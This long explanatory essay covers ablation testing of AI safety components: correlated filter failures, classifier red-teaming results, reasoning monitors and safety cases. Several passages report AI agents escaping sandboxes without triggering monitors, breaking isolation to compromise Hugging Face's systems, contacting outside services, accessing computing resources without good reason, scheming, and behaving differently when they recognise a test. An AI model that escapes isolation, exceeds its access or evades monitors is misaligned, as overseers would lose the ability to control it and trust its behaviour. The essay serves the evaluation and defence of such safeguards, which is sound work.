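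The company can measure the 90 or the 40 without switching anything off. It can run both filters on every request and have a reviewer check the ones that only one of them blocked. But the logs will not show which requests both filters missed, and estimating their number by assuming independence is reliable only if the filters fail independently. In the independent case, the estimate is 90 × 90/810 = 10, which is correct. When the failures have shared causes, the same formula gives 40 × 40/860, or about 2, but the true number is 60.

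### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers once relied heavily on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority decides the output. If the assumption holds, the majority should almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

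Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran them on a million further test cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%.

More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases. That is roughly ten times the 127 or so expected from the individual failure rates if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, above the 2.33 needed at the 99% level.

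The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, written in California, failed on all of them. If the failures were independent, about 0.3 shared failures would be expected. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8, even though it was right on 99.9% of all cases. Yet it was right on all 53 cases where version 9 failed. Likewise, a filter's overall miss rate is a poor guide to how well it backs up another filter.

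Some inputs are hard for everyone, and several programmers independently made the same subtle mistakes, such as overlooking one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others, so the use of students rather than professionals may not explain the result. The researchers limit the result to this application and conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

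Two AI filters can fail together for more reasons than two students can, since developers often build the filters from the same language model and training data.

### Harm too rare to appear in a test

The 1,000 harmful requests above were collected deliberately. In ordinary traffic, perhaps one request in 100,000 is harmful. A test of 10,000 ordinary requests then contains 0.1 harmful ones on average, and about 90% of such tests contain none, so the company could delete both filters and see no change.

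Such a clean result can only set an upper limit on the failure rate, which the rule of three approximates. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 10,000 requests, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate at which harmful requests arrive. The company needs a sample of about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including a harmful one.

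Measuring one filter's contribution takes even longer. With shared causes, only 40 in 1,000 harmful requests depend on the request filter, which is one in 2.5 million requests in ordinary traffic. A test would need about 7.5 million requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one that depends on the filter.

By this rule, passing 200 acceptance tests without a failure puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on a radar program's failure rate. The worst of the 27 programs failed on almost 1% of cases, and a program that unreliable would pass 200 random tests about one time in seven. Six programs never failed in a million tests, so their upper bound is 3 in a million. Knight and Leveson estimate that a million such unusual cases would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

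Backups increase the amount of testing needed, because two good filters should very rarely miss the same request. If each filter misses one harmful request in 10,000 and they fail independently, both will miss about one in 100 million. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 300 million harmful requests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires.

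A monitor can thus make no visible difference for months and then matter a great deal. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has a monitor that reads its models' reasoning, but it was not running at the time. The company says the monitor would probably have caught the activity. That is a judgement about what would have happened, not a measurement, but no ablation on ordinary traffic would have suggested it.

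### Anthropic's classifiers with and without each part

Developers can avoid the problem of rare harm by testing on deliberate attacks. Anthropic did this with classifiers that stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an input classifier that checks requests and an output classifier that checks the reply as the model writes it. The researchers offered outsiders payment to attack the system, then replayed a random 10% of those attacks on four versions of it.

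| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| With safety training | about 14% |
| With safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

This comparison adds components one at a time and keeps the earlier ones in place, so the credit each component gets depends on the order in which they were added. The output classifier appears to account for only 1.5 points, but it stopped three quarters of the attacks that reached it. If it also stopped three quarters of them without the input classifier, it would account for 10.5 points in the row above. A test with only the output classifier would settle this and show how much the full system depends on the input classifier.

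This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is extremely high. Sharma and colleagues later built classifiers that refused less ordinary traffic, using a narrower set of rules on chemical weapons. On a held-out set of 5,681 attacks, these classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Pairing the 0.5% from the earlier experiment with the 0.38 points from this one would describe a system that nobody tested.

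One attack on the prototype seemed to succeed completely, but only because the surrounding software kept delivering up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. Although the classifier worked, it had no effect on those tokens.

The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduced the overhead much further. The paper compared four systems and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

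| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if it is suspicious | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

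The cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the newest system were no more robust than the oldest, it would still have at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed too.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% amounts to 50 refusals in every 100,000 requests. If only one of the 100,000 requests is harmful, at least 49 of the 50 refusals are false alarms.

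The newest system also shows that a good backup catches what the main component misses. A probe is a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model that is answering, and it takes very little compute. On a collection of about 7,000 earlier attack exchanges, the probe alone did slightly worse than a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but combining the two worked much better than combining that classifier with another, smaller one. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the classifier's than the smaller classifier's were, so the probe was more likely to catch what the classifier missed. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to score it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, though equal weights did almost as well.

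### Monitors that do and do not see the reasoning

For agents, the component removed is often one of the monitor's inputs. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that reasoning, the actions, or both. Davies and Bearman define the monitor's uplift as the gain from seeing the reasoning, compared with seeing the actions alone. Measuring uplift therefore involves a leave-one-out ablation of the reasoning.

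OpenAI has made such measurements easier to repeat by releasing test data and code for a score called g-mean² (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The score is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that catches 80% of bad cases with 10% false alarms scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. However, the score treats missed bad cases and false alarms alike, even though a 10% false-alarm rate would be unusable in ordinary traffic.

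Published figures on uplift are still patchy. Davies and Bearman checked disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for five indicators that Davies and Bearman consider important. Each indicator, including uplift, had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small open models that run the same layers several times before writing each word, and found that monitors did much worse when they saw only the actions. In selected examples with more repetitions, the final answer became shorter and left out the explanation that would have alerted a monitor, but the reasoning still contained it.

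How useful it is to see a model's reasoning also depends on the model. OpenAI had found that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning showed, which was reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute now finds that recent models are better at this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute reports that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected. OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

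Monitors that see only actions are also becoming less effective. The institute told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all test runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total.

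The model refused in 64% of runs, which left the monitor nothing to catch. If a later model refused every time, removing the monitor would change nothing in this test, and the monitor would look redundant. But it would be needed again as soon as someone found a way to stop the refusals. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so its contribution also depends on how complicated the sandbox makes an escape.

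### Attackers who respond to the change

Attackers try again when a filter stops them, and they look for whatever a company has stopped checking. A test that uses a fixed set of harmful requests leaves out both behaviors.

The notation for hyperparameters can describe this. Write v(S, a) for the share of harmful requests that configuration S stops when attackers use strategy a, and let a\* be the strategy that works best against the full system N. A test that replays those attacks after removing component C measures

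v(N, a\*) − v(N without C, a\*).

Once C is removed, attackers can search again for the strategy that works best against the remaining system. This can only lower the share of attacks stopped, so a test that replays the earlier attacks can understate C's contribution but not overstate it. The bias reverses if the attacks come from people who had faced only the system without C, because C then looks more effective than it will once attackers have adapted to it.

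Both biases may be present in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic measured the fall from 14% to 0.5% using attacks that people had aimed at the guarded system, which tends to understate the classifiers' contribution. It measured the fall from 86% to under 5% using only attacks that had worked on a model without safeguards. Some of those had been designed for guarded systems, but for the rest the result probably overstates the classifiers' contribution.

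The skill of the testers matters as much as the number of attempts. In Anthropic's paid programme, nobody found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the third system in the table above. Outside experts then found such methods, using automated tools and considerable effort. The rule of three would have been falsely reassuring here, because it assumes that future attempts resemble past ones. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and the monitor fixed and varied only how far they optimised the attacks. The miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%.

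The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the monitor has nothing to catch in those tests. Removing the monitor then shows no effect, even if it would catch bad behaviour in real use.

To test an oversight component, the company should therefore pay skilled attackers to develop separate attacks on the system with the filter and the system without it, with the same time and budget for each. This is equivalent to a retuned ablation, except that the people doing the tuning want the system to fail.

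### When to keep a component and when to drop it

Once the company has an estimate, it can compare the harm a component prevents with what the component costs. Let R be the number of harmful requests per year, m the share of them that only component C stops, H the average harm from one that gets through, and K the yearly cost of C, including its false alarms. The company should keep C if

R × m × H > K.

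Suppose the assistant handles 100 million requests a year, of which 1,000 are harmful. The request filter costs $50,000 a year to run. It also wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, which adds $25,000 at 50 cents per annoyed customer, so K is $75,000. If misses share causes, m is 0.04 and the filter stops 40 harmful requests a year that nothing else would stop. It is then worth keeping if the average harm from each of those requests exceeds $75,000/40 = $1,875. If misses are independent, the filter stops 90 such requests and the threshold is $833.

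Using the 900 requests that the filter stops on its own would set the threshold too low, at $83. If each harm cost $100, the company would then keep the filter and spend $75,000 a year to avoid $4,000 of damage.

When the company uses the rule to drop components, it should again remove one at a time and remeasure after each removal. Suppose the average harm is $1,500 and the two filters with shared causes cost $75,000 each. Each filter prevents only $60,000 of additional damage while the other is running, so the company can drop either one. It should then keep the remaining filter, which now stops 900 harmful requests a year and prevents $1.35 million of damage.

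A result of zero needs more care, because the best estimate of m is not zero. Suppose the company removes the request filter, tests 300 harmful requests and finds no extra misses. By the rule of three, m could still be as high as 1%, or 10 requests a year. If each does $5,000 of harm, the filter prevents at most $50,000 a year and the company can drop it. If each could do $1 million of harm, the limit is $10 million, and the test is far too small to justify the removal. The company would have to test 40,000 harmful requests without one extra miss to bring that limit down to $75,000.

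The company could use a middle estimate instead of the upper limit. A common one after no failures in n trials is 1/(n + 2), which gives about 3.3 requests a year, or $3.3 million of harm at $1 million each. The company should still keep the filter. Both calculations assume that attackers won't notice the change. If they might, the company should estimate m from the results of the people paid to attack the reduced system, not from a replay of old requests.

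Nobody knows H precisely, and some harms have no sensible price. The company can still ask whether it would pay $1,875 to stop one more dangerous answer. It can also lower K. If a redesign cut the filter's running cost by 96.5%, the same reduction Anthropic achieved with its newest system, and left the false alarms unchanged, K would fall to $26,750 and the threshold to about $670.

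## How much weight an ablation should carry in a safety case

A company that uses such a calculation to decide whether to keep a filter may have to defend the decision to its board or a regulator. A safety case sets out that defence step by step, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports each claim and look for weak points.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, to the risk that criminals will use an AI model for cyberattacks. The safety case starts from the claim that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Developers break this claim into narrower ones until each can rest directly on evidence. An argument connects the evidence to a claim, or one claim to another, and it usually depends on a side-claim that is easy to leave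 unstated.

One of their example claims is that the developer will take the model offline within a day of the top-level claim becoming false. The evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions.

A defeater is a specific reason for doubt. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. In the example, a reviewer might have evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure, so the test would not show what they would do in an emergency.

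Until someone refutes a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Developers can respond with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. If only a minor doubt remains, they can record it as a residual risk that someone must explicitly accept. Because developers want their case to succeed, Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing people to attack it, including outsiders. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system vulnerable to accidental launch.

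### Use in older industries and in AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and other industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

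OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November, covering the whole path from training to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model moves from research to staff use, and then to the public, only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI relies on four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone.

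*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the practice. Published AI safety cases mainly justify a release by reporting that tests at the end of development found no serious problem. In aerospace, a system is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and testing an engine against bird strikes is only one step. The paper warns of "paper safety", meaning documents that rubber-stamp a conclusion, and calls for a safety case that starts with the design, lists the hazards, records what the developers did about each one, and continues until the system is retired.

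The published work they criticise consists largely of sketches and templates, so companies may do more internally. Their argument still affects when to run an ablation. A team that runs one during development can act on the result and repeat the test when the model changes. If it runs the ablation a week before release, it will be tempted to use the result only to support a decision it has already made.

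### Three claims an ablation might support

The simplest claim is that a safeguard lowers risk. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues read this as an implicit argument for risk reduction, in which the remaining scheming may be a residual risk that the developer accepts. The comparison can support the claim that the method reduces scheming, but it cannot show that the remaining rate is acceptable, because that depends on what a scheming model could do and how often it would get the chance.

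Developers may also claim that they can remove a layer, or that the system would stay safe if that layer failed. A leave-one-out ablation of each layer tests the second claim directly. A small drop in the score supports that claim, although it would count against a claim that the layer adds protection of its own. The developers also need the score with the layer removed, since filters that miss the same requests can produce a small drop while letting many attacks through.

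A third claim is that a dangerous ability depends on a scaffold that outsiders lack. Suppose an agent completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks with its developer's private scaffold and 5% without it. The developer might argue that criminals who obtain only the model could do little harm. But criminals can build their own scaffolds, and nobody tried to improve the reduced system that scored 5%, so the ablation probably overstates how much the ability depends on the private scaffold. To support the claim, the developer would need a retuned ablation, in which skilled people get time and money to build the best replacement they can from public tools.

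Few companies' safety frameworks address this problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that seven of twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on explaining how later improvements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds, affect the company's assessments of what a model can do. Anthropic's framework was among the better ones because it accounts for widely accessible improvements.

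### One argument and its five defeaters

Suppose the company now trains its assistant's model itself, and the training recipe ends with a safety stage that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The company removes this stage, trains the model again and includes the result in its safety case:

- **Claim:** In deployment, the safety stage raises the share of harmful requests that the assistant stops by about 6 percentage points.
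- **Evidence:** The assistant stopped 88.3% of harmful test requests with the stage and 82.0% without it.
- **Argument:** Removing the stage lowered the share by 6.3 points, so the stage accounts for those points and will do so in deployment.
- **Side-claims:** The five premises of the usual argument.

Each premise gives a reviewer something to attack.

| Premise | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
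|---|---|---|
| Only the safety stage changed | The version without it also had less training | A version with the same amount of ordinary training instead |
| The effect does not depend on other parts | The company tested without its request filter, which stops many of the same requests | The same comparison with the filter on |
| Both versions were tuned equally well | The company wrote the prompt for the model with the safety stage, and a different prompt might make the other model refuse as often | A new prompt search for the other model, with the same budget |
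| Neither chance nor selection explains the result | The company trained each version once and picked the largest of several drops | New training runs, fixed in number beforehand, and a list of every comparison |
| The test represents deployment | The requests come from an old list, and attackers will write new ones | Skilled testers attacking each version separately, then monitoring after release |

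The defeater about chance undermines the evidence, and the other four undercut the inference from that evidence to the claim. A rebutting defeater would be direct evidence against the claim, such as customer logs in which the assistant stops no more harmful requests than it did before the company added the stage.

The company can answer two of the defeaters by narrowing its claim. If it runs the ablation on the assistant exactly as it will ship, with the request filter on and the final prompt in place, it can claim that the stage adds about 6 points to this assistant. The narrower claim doesn't resolve the doubts about clean removal, chance and deployment.

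### From one training run to eleven

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose the safety stage either adds 6.3 points or does nothing, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the Greek study.

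The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, as in that study. If the true effect is 6.3, the observed drop of 6.3 lies at the peak of the bell curve. If there is no effect, it lies about one standard deviation from the peak, where the curve is 0.6 times as high. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A reviewer who starts with even odds should move to 1.7 to 1, a 63% probability that the true effect is 6.3 rather than zero.

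With n runs of each version and an average drop equal to the hypothesised effect Δ, the ratio is

LR = exp(nΔ² / 4σ²).

For n = 11 this gives about 280, which moves even odds to 99.6%.

A single pair of runs with this result can give a ratio of at most 1.7 when comparing any effect size with "no effect", because an effect of 6.3 points fits a drop of 6.3 best. The ratio of 280 is less secure because it holds only if the average drop stays at 6.3. If the company chose this comparison because the first drop was large, the average will probably shrink. An average of 4 points over eleven runs would give a ratio of 4.6 and a probability of 82%.

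The calculation also treats the standard deviation as known, although the Greek study's 95% interval for it ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. For a single pair of runs, the likelihood ratio is 6.5 at the lower end of that interval and barely above 1 at the upper end.

Barrett and colleagues note that reviewers should look at how far the evidence moves them from their prior probability, the one they held before seeing it. A high final probability does not mean that the ablation contributed much. If a reviewer was already 95% sure that the safety stage works, and a single pair of runs raises this to 97%, then only two percentage points of the confidence reported in the safety case come from the ablation.

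### Doubt that more runs cannot remove

The eleven runs show only that the stage works on the company's test requests. Suppose a matched control has already settled whether the removal was clean, and the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the result carries over to deployment. If the two remaining doubts are independent, the reviewer can multiply that 70% by the probability that the stage works on the test requests to get the ablation's support for the claim about deployment. The table assumes that the average drop stays at 6.3 points.

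| Runs per version | Likelihood ratio | Effect is real on the test | Effect is real and carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 63% | 44% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 82% | 58% |
| 11 | 280 | 99.6% | 69.8% |
| 40 | 800 million | over 99.99% | 70.0% |

The last column cannot exceed 70%. Going from 11 to 40 runs takes 58 more training runs in total and adds 0.2 points. If the company instead spent the money on testing under realistic conditions, and this raised the chance of transfer from 70% to 90%, confidence would rise by about 20 points.

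The exact ceiling depends on how likely the reviewer thinks the claim is if the result does not carry over, since the table would then give the claim no support. A reviewer who falls back on the original even odds would add half of the remaining 30%, which makes the ceiling 85% regardless of the number of runs.

Longer arguments need much more certainty at each step. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case in which every part had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a reviewer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious method that adds up the doubts, so the parts don't have to be independent. The result here is almost the same, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%.

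By the same arithmetic, an argument that depends on all five ablation premises requires about 99% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. With 90% confidence in each premise, multiplying the five gives 59%, and subtracting the five 10% doubts from 100% gives only 50%. This is a strong reason to make narrow claims that depend on fewer premises.

Nobody can measure a figure like the 70% directly. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgements more repeatable by prompting 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini to act as experts and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts used for comparison. They then used it to rate defeaters in the cyber safety case, such as the possibility that attackers' own datasets would undermine the developer's evaluation, which it rated at 73%. Over ten repeats,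 the estimates for the various defeaters had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The estimates were consistent, but 50 copies of one model can all be wrong in the same way, as can repeated runs on an unrepresentative test.

Many safety engineers distrust this kind of arithmetic. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 practitioners had a positive view of putting numbers on confidence, and 13 had a negative one. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute values mean little and recommend using them only for comparisons, which is also how the table is most useful. A reviewer who doubts the 70% can still see that, after eleven runs, the company should stop retraining and work on the deployment question.

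### What companies have shown so far

Stelling and colleagues published their assessment, a project of the nonprofit SaferAI, in December 2025. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, taken mostly from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median score was 18%.

No company showed that its deployment measures, such as filters and usage monitoring, were good enough to meet its own thresholds, and none scored above 25% on this criterion. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described a way for outsiders to verify those measures, and both left it optional. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable target for those measures, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards below 1%.

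An ablation does little to inform a release decision unless the company has set a target. Suppose the company had promised that its assistant would answer no more than 15% of harmful test requests. The assistant answers 11.7% with the safety stage and 18.0% without it, so the ablation would show that the current system needs the stage to meet the target. Without a target, a reviewer learns that the stage helps but has no agreed way to judge whether 11.7% is low enough.

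These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Practice has also changed since the assessment. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside assessors could check an ablation for some of the problems in the table of defeaters, especially comparisons that the company ran but did not report.

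Published safety cases that rest on a component ablation are hard to find. The nearest example is a planned experiment in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), which describes software that limits what an AI system can do inside a business. The experiment would disable safety layers one at a time, including the permissions filter and the check that an action is valid, and record how each removal changes each safety metric. The paper leaves the full experiment to future work because a comparison with the outer layers removed together already supports its main claims. That comparison is reasonable support for the claim that the layers help as a group, but it cannot show which layer a business could do without.

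The plan has two gaps. It would test each layer only on the scenarios that the layer is meant to handle, so it could miss the layer's effect on other problems. It also leaves out the safeguard that limits the data an action can reach, because the software provides no switch to turn it off. Omitting the switch may be good security design, but it leaves the most firmly built safeguard without ablation evidence.

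### Ablations and other evidence

Developers can also test the whole system, pay people to attack it or study incidents. Each kind of evidence suits a different claim.

| Evidence | What it shows best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the whole system | How often the finished system fails on the test | Which parts prevent failures |
| Adversarial testing | Whether skilled people can make the system fail | How many weaknesses they missed |
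| Incident data | What went wrong in real use | What would have happened with different safeguards |
| Ablation | How much one part changes the result | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

A test of the whole system is more relevant than an ablation to the claim that the system is safe enough to release, and adversarial testing is more demanding than either. But neither whole-system nor adversarial testing shows which safeguard is responsible for a good result. The company needs to know that when it wants to remove a part, reuse it in another product or decide what to repair first.

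Incidents sometimes come close to being natural ablations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models broke out of their isolation during a cybersecurity test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. The monitor that reads the models' reasoning was not running. In September 2026, isolation failed again when an agent in training used a badly configured address system to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that this time monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The contrast suggests that monitoring helps when isolation fails, but the models, tasks and networks differed, so comparing the incidents cannot show how much of the better outcome was due to the monitor.

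The Hugging Face incident also shows that ablation can be dangerous. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. Ablating any oversight component similarly leaves the system with less protection than usual, so developers testing a capable agent need other barriers that do not depend on the removed component.

Developers can combine incident data with a controlled comparison. After a model designed for long tasks had repeatedly worked around its restrictions, OpenAI paused its internal use and rebuilt the safety system. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old system had, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model accessed other computing resources assigned to its owner without a good reason,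 and tried but failed to access some belonging to other employees. The replay is more relevant than an invented test because it used real failures. However, OpenAI built the new safeguards in response to incidents like these, so they may work less well on unfamiliar ones. The replay also compared the whole new system with the old one, so it does not show which change helped.

A second kind of evidence adds most when it could have come out differently. Barrett and colleagues express this with a formula from Assurance 2.0, in which C is the claim, E₁ the first piece of evidence and E₂ the second:

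P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

Suppose the eleven-run ablation leaves a reviewer 70% confident that the safety stage works in deployment. Another eleven runs on the same requests will almost certainly agree with the first, whether or not the result carries over, so confidence stays at about 70%. Suppose instead that skilled attackers test the pipeline with and without the stage under realistic conditions. The reviewer expects them to find a clear benefit 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Before the test, the probability of finding a benefit is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If they find one, confidence rises by a factor of 0.9/0.72 = 1.25, to 87.5%.

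An ablation belongs in a safety case as support for a narrow claim about one component. It is one of the few experiments that can check whether a particular safeguard works by changing that safeguard and nothing else. Without any ablation, the claim that the safeguard works may rest on its designer's opinion. There is still a reasonable case for keeping ablations out of high-stakes decisions altogether. They depend on several premises that can fail without any visible sign, a board may give too much weight to a precise figure such as 6.3 points, and severe harm is too rare for most ablations to measure. However, tests of the whole system also have trouble with rare harm and unrealistic conditions. The claim that the system is safe enough needs evidence about the risk that remains with every safeguard in place.

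An ablation can carry more weight when its result goes against the developer. Suppose the company repeats the comparison with eleven runs per version, and the average drop is only 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +3.9. This rules out the 6-point effect that the company claimed for this test in its safety case, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 200 to 1 against it, but does not show that the safety stage is useless. The company could reply that the stage might work better in deployment than in the test, but it would need other evidence for that, because the experiment it had cited no longer supports the claim.
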